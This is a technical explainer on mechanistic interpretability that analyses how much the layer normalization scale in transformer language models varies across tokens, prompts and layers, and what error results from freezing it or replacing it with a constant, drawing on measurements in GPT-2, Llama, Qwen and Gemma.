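# How much the layer normalization scale varies across prompts and positions, and when it can be treated as a constant

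## The normalization scale and what it means to freeze it

A transformer language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives, at each token, a probability for every possible next token. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding of the token plus an embedding of its position. Attention layers, which move information between tokens through parallel units called heads, add to it, and so do MLP layers, which process each token separately. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, write the result as a plain sum:

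residual vector = token embedding + position embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the last residual vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A fixed function then turns the logits into probabilities.

A sum is convenient for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithms a trained network runs, because researchers can study each term separately. But before the residual vector enters any layer, a normalization step divides it by the normalization scale, σ, a number computed from that same vector.

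### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced LayerNorm in 2016 to stabilize training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, give its formula, here for a vector x of d numbers:

μ = (1/d) Σ xᵢ

σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + ε )

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the mean of the entries and σ is their standard deviation. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The gain γ and the bias β are vectors the model learns in training, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in 2019, uses the same formula without subtracting the mean.

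This example normalizes the vector (7, 1, 1, −1) with every gain set to one, every bias set to zero, and ε left out. LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 2, which gives (5, −1, −1, −3). The mean of the squares of these entries is 36/4 = 9, so σ is 3 and the output is roughly (1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1). RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. The mean of the squares of the original entries is 52/4 = 13, so σ is about 3.61 and the output is roughly (1.94, 0.28, 0.28, −0.28).

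Doubling the input to (14, 2, 2, −2) doubles the centred vector and raises σ to 6, so LayerNorm returns the same output as before, whereas a linear map would have doubled its output.

The division is the only culprit. Subtracting the mean amounts to multiplying by a fixed matrix P = I − (1/d)11ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Applying the gain amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix G with γ on its diagonal. After the normalization comes another weight matrix W with a bias b, so

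W·LN(x) + b = (WGP)x/σ + (Wβ + b)

One can compute WGP and Wβ + b once and store them as the new weights and bias. Interpretability researchers call this folding, and TransformerLens, a software library many of them use, does it by default. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses folded weights in all its experiments, so the model's LayerNorm functions only normalize, and its output probabilities are unchanged. GPT-2 Small, the model studied in the paper, uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so folding the last normalization into the unembedding requires a separate copy of that matrix.

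The division can't be handled the same way because σ depends on the input text. Baroni and colleagues point out that LayerNorm differs in this respect from batch normalization, an older technique that becomes a linear map after training.

One can also centre earlier, by subtracting the mean from everything the layers write to the residual stream. The residual vector then always has mean zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm compute the same σ.

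### Scale and norm

For a centred vector, σ is just the vector's length in other units. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, so, leaving out ε,

σ = ‖x‖/√d

In the example, the centred vector has norm 6 and √d is 2, so σ is 3. Dividing a published residual stream norm by √d therefore gives the scale. In the largest GPT-2 model, where d is 1,600, a norm of 400 means a scale of 10. Under LayerNorm, this works only if the vector is centred. Otherwise ‖x‖² = d(σ² + μ²), and the norm overstates the scale. For the uncentred vector above, ‖x‖² = 4 × (9 + 4) = 52.

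Dividing by the normalization scale gives every centred vector the same length, √d. When McDougall and colleagues fed artificial inputs to an attention head, they simulated LayerNorm by rescaling each input to length √d.

### GPT-2 and its loss

Most of the evidence on freezing comes from GPT-2, a family of four models that OpenAI released in 2019: Small (124 million parameters), Medium, Large and XL (1.5 billion). They are tiny by current standards, but Baroni and colleagues chose them because interpretability researchers use them widely. GPT-2 Small has a residual vector of 768 numbers and 12 blocks, each made of one attention layer and one MLP layer.

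Researchers usually measure damage to such a model with cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p over a body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. On OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data, Baroni and colleagues measured a loss of 3.10 for the original GPT-2 Small and 2.56 for XL. These losses correspond to typical probabilities (geometric means) of about 4.5% and 7.7% for the correct token. An increase of 0.03 nats lowers the typical probability by about 3% of its value.

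### Why researchers freeze the scale

One use is crediting components with their effect on the logits. If σ is a fixed number, the logits split into a sum with one term per head or MLP layer, and each term can count as that component's contribution. This is direct logit attribution (DLA). With r for the last residual vector, c for one component's output and U for the unembedding, Baroni and colleagues write it as

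DLA(c) = LN_cached(c)·U

where LN_cached divides by the σ of the original run. It estimates the direct effect, which allows the scale to change:

DE(c) = LN(r)·U − LN(r − c)·U

The two can differ a good deal in an ordinary model. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which studies a model trained on the board game Othello, describes the same trick as widely used and notes that it makes LayerNorm linear without changing the computed result. That is true of the sum of all the terms, but not once a term is removed.

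Researchers also freeze σ when they approximate activation patching with gradients. In activation patching, they run the model on a clean prompt that produces the right behaviour and on a corrupted one, copy a single activation from the clean run into the corrupted run, and record how the output changes. Each component needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from a gradient, using two forward passes and one backward pass. However, an ordinary gradient includes the response of σ: when one component grows, σ grows, and every other component shrinks. If the change points along the centred residual vector itself, the gradient through LayerNorm is practically zero, for the same reason that doubling the example vector had no effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proposes Layernorm Freeze, which treats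 σ as a constant during the backward pass. The gradient then measures a component's contribution before any rescaling, which the standard gradient underestimates.

Freezing σ also simplifies graphs of interacting features, in which nodes are features and arrows are influences. A feature here is a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent one concept. Researchers find features by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few such directions. If σ can vary, nearly every feature influences nearly everything downstream, because each one changes the scale that later layers divide by. Fixing σ removes the arrows that come from this effect.

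### Cached scale and constant scale

Baroni and colleagues cite several of these works together under the phrase "freezing LayerNorm", which covers two practices that share little beyond the missing nonlinearity.

A cached scale is the σ that a token had at a given normalization step in the original run. The researcher runs the model once, stores σ for every token at every step, and keeps those values fixed while removing a component, changing it, or measuring its contribution to the output. GPT-2 Small has 25 normalization steps, two per block and one before the unembedding, so a 100-token prompt gives 2,500 values, and each new prompt gives a new set. If no component is removed or changed, the frozen model's output is exactly the original output.

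A constant scale is one number per normalization layer, used for all tokens and prompts. GPT-2 Small would need 25 of them. Baroni and colleagues define a replacement called FakeLN, which uses an average of σ over the tokens of a batch instead of the computed σ. This changes the output even before any intervention. If the average were 2.5, the example vector with its σ of 3 would come out as (2, −0.4, −0.4, −1.2), with every entry 20% too large. GPT-2 needs further training to adapt to this change. According to Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), the model "absolutely does not work" with linearized LayerNorm before then.

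Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers, then traced features backwards through GPT-2 Small on a prompt of the user's choice. They used cached LayerNorm scales and held fixed both these scales and the attention patterns (the weights that determine how much information moves from one token to another). For the prompt "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", the trace from a feature in block 3 leads back to a feature for names ending in "anda" and another for "Amanda". Such traces include only attention layers, because MLP layers have their own nonlinearity, which freezing σ does not remove.

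In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku with a trained substitute made of interpretable features. They also froze the attention patterns and normalization denominators separately for each prompt. After a correction for the substitute's errors, their linear model reproduces the original outputs on that prompt exactly. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere, and they measured the drift by perturbing both models. One layer after the perturbation, the effects were still fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies compounded over later layers. The sizes of the effects were less accurate than their directions. They suspect this is because the denominators were frozen, but they did not isolate that from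 the other approximations.

McDougall and colleagues treat the scale differently in different experiments. They study a head in GPT-2 Small that lowers the logits of words already in the text. When they edited the outputs of earlier heads and passed the change on to later ones, they used a cached scale, meaning the scaling factor from the original forward pass. In a related test, they added increasing multiples of one head's output to the input of these suppressing heads, and attention to a name rose whether or not LayerNorm was frozen. They ignored the scale when ranking which tokens the head suppresses most, which is safe because dividing a whole list of logits by one positive number doesn't change the ranking.

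Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, come closer to treating the scale as constant. They studied a one-layer transformer to find which output tokens each feature promotes in general, rather than on a particular prompt. Their formula multiplies the feature's direction by the MLP's output weights, a projection that removes the mean, a diagonal matrix that approximates the scaling, and the unembedding, none of which depends on the text. They list a poor linearization of LayerNorm as one of three ways the result could overstate a feature's effect, and they checked by subtracting features on real text and running the rest of the model. Removing a feature for Arabic script made Arabic tokens less likely, as predicted, and they concluded that the problem does not arise in practice. The check is good evidence of which tokens a feature promotes but weaker evidence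 of how strongly it promotes them. Errors also have little chance to build up in a one-layer model.

A cached scale is accurate when σ barely changes under an intervention on that prompt, while a constant scale first requires σ to be similar across prompts and across the tokens within them. Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose the centred vector (5, −1, −1, −3) is the sum of (4, −2, 0, −2) from one attention head and (1, 1, −1, −1) from everything else. With the cached σ of 3, removing the head leaves (0.33, 0.33, −0.33, −0.33). In the real model σ falls to 1, so the result is (1, 1, −1, −1), three times as large. This would happen even if every token of every prompt had a σ of exactly 3 before the intervention, which is the ideal case for a constant. Conversely, if one token has a σ of 3 and its neighbour a σ of 30, no single constant fits both, but a small edit to either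 token may barely change its σ.

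## How much error a constant scale causes for a given spread

With a constant scale, a token's normalized vector is too long or too short. The size of the error depends only on the ratio between the token's σ and the constant.

### The error at one token

Let x be a token's centred residual vector and s the constant. Leaving the gain and bias aside, LayerNorm outputs x/σ. Dividing by the constant gives

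x/s = (σ/s) · (x/σ)

which is the correct output multiplied by σ/s. The length is wrong whenever σ differs from s, but the direction is always right. A gain multiplies the correct and incorrect vectors alike, and the layer adds the bias after the division, so neither changes the ratio.

When a constant s replaces a token's scale σ, the squared error is (σ/s − 1)² as a share of the correct output's squared length. This error can be much larger when σ is above s than when it is below. A token with σ near zero gets an output near zero, so its error is at most 100%, while a token with σ ten times s has an error of 8,100%.

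*Hardware-Efficient Softmax and Layer Normalization with Guaranteed Normalization for Edge Devices* (2026) defines the error of an approximate LayerNorm as |1 − σ_out|, where σ_out is the standard deviation of the normalized output. With a constant scale s and unit gain, σ_out is σ/s, so the two definitions differ only by a square.

### The average error over many tokens

With unit gain, every correct output has the same squared length, d, so all tokens count equally in the average. Writing E for an average over tokens, the average squared error is

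E[(σ/s − 1)²] = E[σ²]/s² − 2E[σ]/s + 1

This is a quadratic in 1/s, the number that multiplies the vector. It is lowest at

1/s = E[σ]/E[σ²]

and its value there is 1 − E[σ]²/E[σ²]. Since E[σ²] is the squared mean plus the variance, the minimum equals

CV²/(1 + CV²)

where CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of σ over the tokens divided by its mean. If s is simply the mean of σ, the error is CV². The least-squares constant is larger than the mean by a factor of 1 + CV².

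| CV of σ | Squared error with the mean | Squared error with the least-squares constant | Least-squares constant ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 1.0025 |
| 10% | 1.00% | 0.99% | 1.01 |
| 30% | 9.00% | 8.26% | 1.09 |

When the spread is small, the choice of constant hardly matters. The error grows with the square of the spread, so tripling the CV makes the error eight or nine times as large.

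Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, fade out normalization during training and need a multiplier c to put in its place. They also choose it by least squares, and for LayerNorm their formula is

c = E[‖γ ⊙ x‖²/σ] / E[‖γ ⊙ x‖²]

With unit gain, and ignoring ε, ‖x‖² is dσ². The numerator becomes d·E[σ] and the denominator d·E[σ²], which gives the multiplier derived above. With a learned gain, tokens whose vectors point along high-gain dimensions count more. The derivation still holds if we weight the averages accordingly, but a CV computed from σ alone gives only an approximate error.

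### One large token in 512

If the first token in a sequence of 512 has a σ of 10 and the other 511 have a σ of 1, the mean σ is 521/512, about 1.018, and the mean square is 611/512, about 1.193. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.397 and the CV about 0.39, even though 511 of the tokens have the same σ.

Dividing by the mean multiplies those 511 outputs by 0.98 and the first by 9.8. Dividing by the least-squares constant, 611/521 or about 1.17, multiplies the 511 by 0.85 and the first by 8.5. This lowers the average squared error from 15.2% to 13.2% by making the first token slightly less wrong, but it raises the length error of all the others from under 2% to almost 15%.

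A better choice here is the mean over ordinary positions, meaning those that are not the first in the sequence or an end-of-text or padding token, which is 1. This constant gives exactly the right output at the 511 ordinary positions and raises the average error only to 15.8%, all of it at the first token. A second constant for the first position would remove that error too, and the layer would still be linear at each position.

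Researchers have tried all of these choices except a single mean over ordinary positions. Baroni and colleagues average σ over every token in a batch, and Kanavalau and colleagues take least-squares averages over every position. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* starts with two constants per layer, one from the first tokens of 16 OpenWebText prompts and one from the remaining tokens. A poor constant does less harm than the example suggests if training continues afterwards, because the gain can grow to offset a factor shared by all ordinary tokens, although it cannot offset differences between tokens.

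### Measuring the spread

The example also shows that a single pooled CV is a poor summary, because it depends on prompt length. With the same two values of σ, the CV is 0.98 for a 64-token sequence and 0.20 for a 2,048-token sequence, so two measurements of the same model could differ fivefold.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured residual norms in seven models on ten collections of text to find out whether steering (adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour) should preserve the norm. Three quarters of the way through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the CV was 8.0% over the last tokens of prompts and 140.0% over all prompt tokens. By the formula above, the best constant would leave 0.6% of the squared output unexplained for the last tokens and 66% for all tokens. They trace the difference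 to the first few positions, where norms follow a separate distribution. A fair test should therefore treat those positions separately from the rest, with a plot of σ against position to check where they end.

The spread also has to be measured separately for each normalization layer. Residual vectors tend to lengthen with depth, so pooling the layers would count that growth as spread, even though each layer gets its own constant. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) computes the coefficient of variation (CV) for each layer over the last tokens of 5,918 question–answer pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the CV ranges from 1.7% to 13.4%, so the squared error is about 60 times larger in the worst layer than in the best.

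The variance at each layer then splits into two parts:

Var(σ) = variance of the prompt means + average variance within a prompt

The variance of σ can be split into a part between prompts and a part within prompts, with each prompt weighted by its number of tokens. Suppose half the prompts have a σ of 0.9 at every token and the other half 1.1. The CV is 10%, and all the variation is between prompts. If instead every prompt has a σ of 0.9 at half its tokens and 1.1 at the rest, the CV is still 10%, but all the variation is within prompts. A constant of 1 causes the same average error in both cases. Giving each prompt its own constant would remove the error in the first case but wouldn't reduce it in the second. The two cases can't be distinguished from samples of last tokens, which contain only one token per prompt.

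The spread due to the first position can be entirely within prompts. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports that, in two models given the same start marker, the first token's norm (2026) was identical across eight prompts but about 14 times the typical norm at later positions.

Even for one layer and one kind of position, a CV can hide rare large values. A CV of 10% could mean that every token is 10% off, or that one token in 10,000 has a σ eleven times that of the rest. Percentiles distinguish these cases if they reach far enough into the tail. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that, for one of its models, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the norm among residual vectors that point in similar directions are 0.72 and 1.30 times the group's mean. These percentiles describe most tokens well, but detecting a one-in-10,000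 outlier would require the 99.99th percentile or the maximum.

Finally, the spread depends on the text. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Aparin and Gaintseva found CVs from 5.2% on biomedical questions to 13.2% on news articles. For Gemma-2-9B-it, which also normalizes the output of each layer, they ranged from 17.5% to 88.1%. The mean can shift as well. If a constant s comes from one source and the new source has mean m and standard deviation v, the average squared error is

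(m/s − 1)² + (v/s)²

If the new source's mean scale is 20% above the constant and its CV is 5%, the error is 4.4%, compared with 0.25% for a constant fitted to that source. A test should therefore fit the constant on one source and measure the error on others. Kanavalau and colleagues list distribution shift and outlying activations as open questions for their method. When Baroni and colleagues' GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was evaluated on The Pile, a broader collection of text than the one used for fine-tuning, a very small number of sequences raised the mean loss to 130 nats, while the median was 1.09.

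### From output error to loss

The rise in loss from a 1% squared error in a layer's normalized output depends on how the rest of the network processes the error.

In attention, a token's query vector is scored against the key vector of each token it can attend to, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Leaving biases aside, a constant scale multiplies each score by σ/s for the query's token and by σ/s for the key's token. If both vectors are 10% too long, the score is 21% too large. In the 512-token example with the mean as constant, every score against the first token grows almost tenfold, so the error at that position affects every position that attends to it. Suppose a query scores 2 against the first token and 0 against the only other token it can attend to. The correct weights are 88% and 12%, but with the constant scale the first token gets practically all the attention.

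An error in the length of an MLP layer's input also changes the direction of its output. GPT-2 applies a curved function called GELU to each neuron's input. Raising an input from 1 to 1.1 increases the output by 13%, while moving one from −1 to −1.1 shrinks the output by 6%, so the ratios between the neurons' outputs change. An error in the length of a layer's output also changes the direction of the residual sum, even when the output's own direction is correct. If a residual vector of length 10 receives a perpendicular output of length 6 instead of 5, the sum turns by about 4 degrees.

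Errors in a vector's length and errors in its direction have different effects. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved the residual vectors of Pythia-410M, a small language model, by a fixed distance in layers 8 to 15, where norms are typically 15 to 25. They did this either by changing the vectors' length or by rotating them. A distance of 1 raised the loss by 0.009 nats when it changed the length and by 0.368 when it changed the direction. At a distance of 5, the increases were 0.70 and 3.76. On a test of subject–verb agreement, however, changes in length did more harm than rotations. At a distance of 5, they lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotations.

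Constant scales could well cause a larger loss than the small one that slight changes of length caused in Pythia, which still had its LayerNorm. In Pythia, the next normalization step removed the change from each layer's input, and only the balance between old and new terms in the residual sum remained off. With constant scales, the error would go straight into the layer.

Later layers can also shrink an error. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) quantized Qwen3-32B and a randomly initialized copy of it, rounding the weights to a few bits. The relative errors in the weights were nearly the same, but the final error in the residual stream was 5.5 times larger in the random copy. In the trained model, the new error from each block tended to point against the error already present. When they removed this opposition in blocks 17 to 48, the final relative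 error almost tripled. However, rotation made up 89% to 99% of the squared error in the trained model, so the result is weaker evidence about errors that start as pure changes of length.

The damage an error does also depends on where it occurs. Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026), in *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, rounded one attention matrix at a time in nine models and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Among matrices of the same type at 3 bits, the size of the rounding error typically explained about 4% of the variance in the damage. In some groups the errors were nearly equal from layer to layer, so they could hardly have predicted the damage, which still varied substantially. The matrices that produce values, the vectors that attention copies between tokens, accounted for the largest share of the damage in seven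 of the nine models. Dewage and colleagues suggest this is because errors in values reach the output without passing through the softmax. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* similarly reports that the normalization before the values was more sensitive to having its scale frozen than the one before the queries and keys.

*Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) gives a formula for this dependence on location. For small rounding errors, the rise in perplexity is a sum over layers of the squared relative weight error times a constant specific to the layer. There is no first-order term because training has brought the loss to a minimum with respect to the weights. That argument only partly covers a constant scale, because a constant scale acts like a different change of weights at each token. The minimum rules out a first-order effect when every token's output is scaled by the same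 factor. But if the tokens with a large σ are also the ones for which a longer output would raise the loss, the increase in loss is proportional to the spread, which is much larger than its square when the spread is small.

Loss can also understate the damage from an approximation. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) compares rounding errors in activations with random noise of the same total size. On Llama-3.2-3B, the two differed by only 0.1 in perplexity, yet the noise made the model fail more than twice as many of the questions it could originally answer. A test of constant scales should therefore measure task performance as well as loss, with all the constants in place at once, because errors from different layers interact. In GPT-2 Small, replacing every σ at once without gradual fine-tuning left the loss undefined or far above 20 nats, compared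 with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among the model's 50,257 tokens.

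## What has been measured at ordinary and exceptional positions

### Growth from layer to layer

Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner had each noticed that residual vectors get longer with depth, and in 2023 they pooled their measurements. Turner had run dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and plotted a histogram of the norms at each one. Between layers 5 and 41 the norm grew by a factor of about 1.045 per layer, which compounds to 1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9 over those 36 layers. The scale σ rises by the same factor.

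Among the other models, the norm grew faster than exponentially in GPT-2 Small, and it sometimes fell in some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia.

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that LayerNorm makes old information hard to delete. To erase a feature, a layer would have to add its exact negative, but the layer receives only the normalized vector, so it is hard to match the feature's length. Making each layer's new features 4.5% longer than the previous layer's has a similar effect, because the old features become smaller relative to the new ones. By layer 41, a feature that enters at layer 5 and keeps its length has about a fifth of its former share of the normalized vector. They call this explanation a guess, but they did find the growth in the weights. The matrices through which attention heads write grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When they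 fed random normalized vectors to the MLP layers, the outputs also grew at that rate from layer 30 to layer 43, although they were much larger than the outputs on real text.

This growth with depth is compatible with a constant scale, because each normalization layer has its own constant. If σ were 10 for every token at layer 5 and 49 for every token at layer 41, two constants would reproduce both layers exactly. Only differences between tokens at the same layer cause an error. Pooling layers 5 to 41 of GPT-2 XL would give a CV of about 46% even if every token at each layer had the same σ.

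*HAAN* (2025), a method for speeding up normalization, relies on the logarithm of 1/σ falling almost linearly over the later layers of a language model. It uses sample texts to find the range of layers where a line fits best, then predicts σ in those layers instead of computing it. This is good evidence that σ grows regularly with depth, but not that tokens at the same layer have similar scales.

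### Ordinary positions in GPT-2

Turner's histograms are relevant to the spread within a layer, but he and Heimersheim published a growth rate and no coefficient of variation. In 2024, Heimersheim set out to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small. He was optimistic partly because the spread of σ across samples "isn't that large", so a fixed number "might kinda work", but he gave no figure for the spread.

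Baroni and colleagues later compared the norms of first tokens and other tokens at each layer of GPT-2 Medium, but they also did not report a CV. There seems to be no published CV for ordinary positions in any GPT-2 or Pythia model, which is odd because it is easy to measure. Vardhan and Teja gave typical norms of 15 to 25 for Pythia-410M, but that range covers eight layers at once, so it does not show the variation within a layer.

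Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They studied 454 combinations of model and layer, including GPT-2 and models of images, proteins and genomes. They normalized each token before measuring outliers because differences in scale between tokens would have distorted their measure, and they found that those differences were largest in vision transformers. So language models are not the worst case, but the spread in GPT-2 could still be 5% or 25%.

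### Ordinary positions in newer models

Aparin and Gaintseva give the fullest figures for newer models. They measured norms, but Llama, Qwen and Gemma all use RMSNorm, so σ has the same CV as the norm. The table gives the CV three quarters of the way through each model, averaged over their ten collections of text.

| Model | Last prompt token | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
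| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.0% | 15.4% | 365.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 89.6% | 126.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.0% | 12.5% | 140.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.8% | 15.7% | 149.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 7.7% | 13.7% | 220.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7.2% | 11.0% | 478.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.7% | 21.1% | 99.6% |

The first column uses one token from each prompt, so it measures how much σ varies between prompts. In the six Llama and Qwen models, the CV for a single collection ran from 4.5% to 14.6%, which gives a squared error of 0.2% to 2.1% with the least-squares constant. Model size made little difference, as the 70-billion-parameter model had about the same spread as the 8-billion ones. The kind of text mattered more. On OpenWebText, the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and the 70-billion one had CVs of 12.7% to 14.6%, near the top of the range. Prompts from one collection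 often end in similar ways, which probably makes these figures lower than they would be for tokens in the middle of a text.

Generated tokens are a better test of a constant, because they include many positions from each response. In the five instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models, the norm's CV was 11.0% to 15.7%, and a single constant would leave a squared error of 1.2% to 2.4%. In most of the instruction-tuned models, the mean norm hardly changed across generated positions, so the spread comes from the tokens and their context rather than from their position. These are the best published figures for ordinary positions, but they come from text that the models wrote themselves, which may be more uniform than text from the web.

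Llama-3.1-8B, the base model without instruction tuning, is an exception. Its CV was 8.8% over last prompt tokens but 89.6% over generated ones, and Aparin and Gaintseva describe it as less stable when it generates freely. A few very long vectors could explain the high CV. If one token in a thousand were 30 times as long as the rest, the CV would be about 90% even with no other variation.

A single constant fits Gemma-2-9B-it less well. By the same formula, its CV of 52.7% over last prompt tokens gives an error of 22%. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the difference to Gemma's extra normalization of each layer's output, but did not test this by training a model without it. Whatever the cause, the spread measured in Llama is a poor estimate of the spread in Gemma.

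The CV also depends on depth. Across the seven models it was consistently lowest after the last block, just before the final normalization. This is convenient for direct logit attribution, which uses the final scale.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a small spread. The squared norm of a vector with d independent random entries is a sum of d terms whose deviations largely cancel, so nearly all such vectors have almost the same length (thin-shell concentration). The paper compares seven models on 40 prompts each and reports that the CV at each layer is small and shrinks with d at the predicted rate.

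If the entries of a residual vector were independent and normally distributed, the CV of its norm would be about 1/√(2d), or 1.1% for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. Aparin and Gaintseva measured 8.0% in the instruction-tuned version, which is about seven times as much and is what the formula gives for only 78 independent entries. The entries of a real residual vector are far from independent, so the formula can't replace a measurement.

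The largest norms can be further from the mean than a moderate CV suggests. *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough* (2026) reports full distributions for small looped language models, which pass each token through the same block several times. In a model with 44 million parameters, the norms of 20,480 tokens had a CV of 16%, close to the figures for generated tokens in Llama. The 99th percentile was 1.55 times the mean, and the maximum was 2.1 times the mean. In a normal distribution with the same CV, the 99th percentile would be only 1.37 times the mean.

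A second version of that model, trained with a loss after every loop rather than only after the last, had a mean norm of 63,347 and a median of 2,986. Dividing by the mean scale would shrink the typical token's vector to about a twentieth of its proper length. These models are unusual, and the measurements don't directly show how much norms vary in GPT-2 or Llama. But they show that a normalized model can function with very uneven norms, because normalization removes the differences before any layer reads the vector.

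### The first position

The first token of a sequence is the clearest exception. Baroni and colleagues ran 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens through GPT-2 Medium and found that the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. Because the model has 1,024 dimensions, this raises σ from about 16 to 113. They trace the jump to attention in that layer. The first token's norm is typically close to ten times that of the others, so dividing by a constant suited to ordinary tokens would make the first token's normalized vector almost ten times too long.

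Heimersheim and Turner had found the same kind of exception in GPT-2 XL. When a prompt began with an end-of-text token, the residual stream norm at that position grew very large in the first layers and then did not follow the steady 4.5% growth per layer, so they excluded that position from their averages.

Newer models behave the same way. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) plots token norms for many versions of LLaMA2, LLaMA3.1, LLaMA3.2, Phi3 and Qwen2, and all of them have tokens with very high norms, especially the initial token. A model and its fine-tuned versions show similar patterns. In the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, the CV levels off after the first few positions. Those early positions inflate the last column of the table. A single outlier in a 100-token prompt would need a norm about 94 times that of the other tokens to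 produce the 479% reported for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Most of this length comes from a handful of the vector's entries, which researchers call massive activations. According to *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), they occur in Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and they reach about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, in which the largest entry was 3,818. That entry alone makes σ at least about 60 in a vector of 4,096 numbers.

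The first token's vector is exceptional only between certain early and late layers. Sun and colleagues describe how one or two early layers add huge entries to it, which stay in the residual sum through the middle of the model until one or a few late layers add nearly the same values with the opposite sign. Qwen3 8B has 72 layers, counting attention and MLP layers separately. The huge entries appear at the 14th, which is the MLP layer of block 7, and the 70th and 72nd cancel them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) similarly finds that in Qwen3-4B the first token's vector is comparable to the others until layer 7, where it suddenly grows. In such a model the first position would need its own constant at most normalization steps, but perhaps not at the earliest ones or at the final one, where the vector is back in the usual range.

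### Why the first token grows

Part of the explanation is that in GPT-2 and Llama each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token's vector at every layer depends only on which token it is. Heimersheim and Turner pointed out that this makes the vector predictable. They attribute the steady growth at other positions to the difficulty of deleting old information. That difficulty doesn't arise at the first position, because the weights can learn exactly what to add and what to cancel.

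This shows why an unusual curve is possible at the first position, but not what produces it. Sun and colleagues worked out the steps in Llama 2 7B. With only one token to attend to, the attention weights are all 1, and the attention layer reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix. That matrix turns almost any first token towards one particular direction. An early MLP layer then responds to this direction, and for a few entries of the residual vector its output is approximately

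output ≈ λ(s · h)²

where h is the normalized input, s the direction and λ a very large number. Because of the square, doubling the alignment with s quadruples the output. All the affected entries share nearly the same s, so they grow together and keep nearly fixed proportions.

They then placed every token of the vocabulary at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4% and 99.9% of the tokens developed massive activations. Most of the few that did not were rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had hardly changed from their random initial values. Tokens that developed massive activations at the first position rarely did so later in a sequence.

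GPT-2 Medium evidently produces its massive activations differently, since the jump comes from attention and not from an MLP layer. This fits an experiment in which Sun and colleagues trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model with different layers in place of the MLP. Massive activations appeared in every version. The largest entry was 3,369 with the GELU function that GPT-2 uses. In a model made only of attention layers, it was 637 and built up gradually over several layers.

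At the first position, σ depends only on the first token. GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens, so σ there can take at most 50,257 values at each normalization step. If every prompt begins with the same start token, σ takes only one value at each step, and a separate constant for that position is exact. This is why the first token's norm was identical across eight prompts in the measurements mentioned earlier. Without a fixed start token, the constant is only approximate, and how much σ varies with the choice of first token also seems to be unmeasured for GPT-2.

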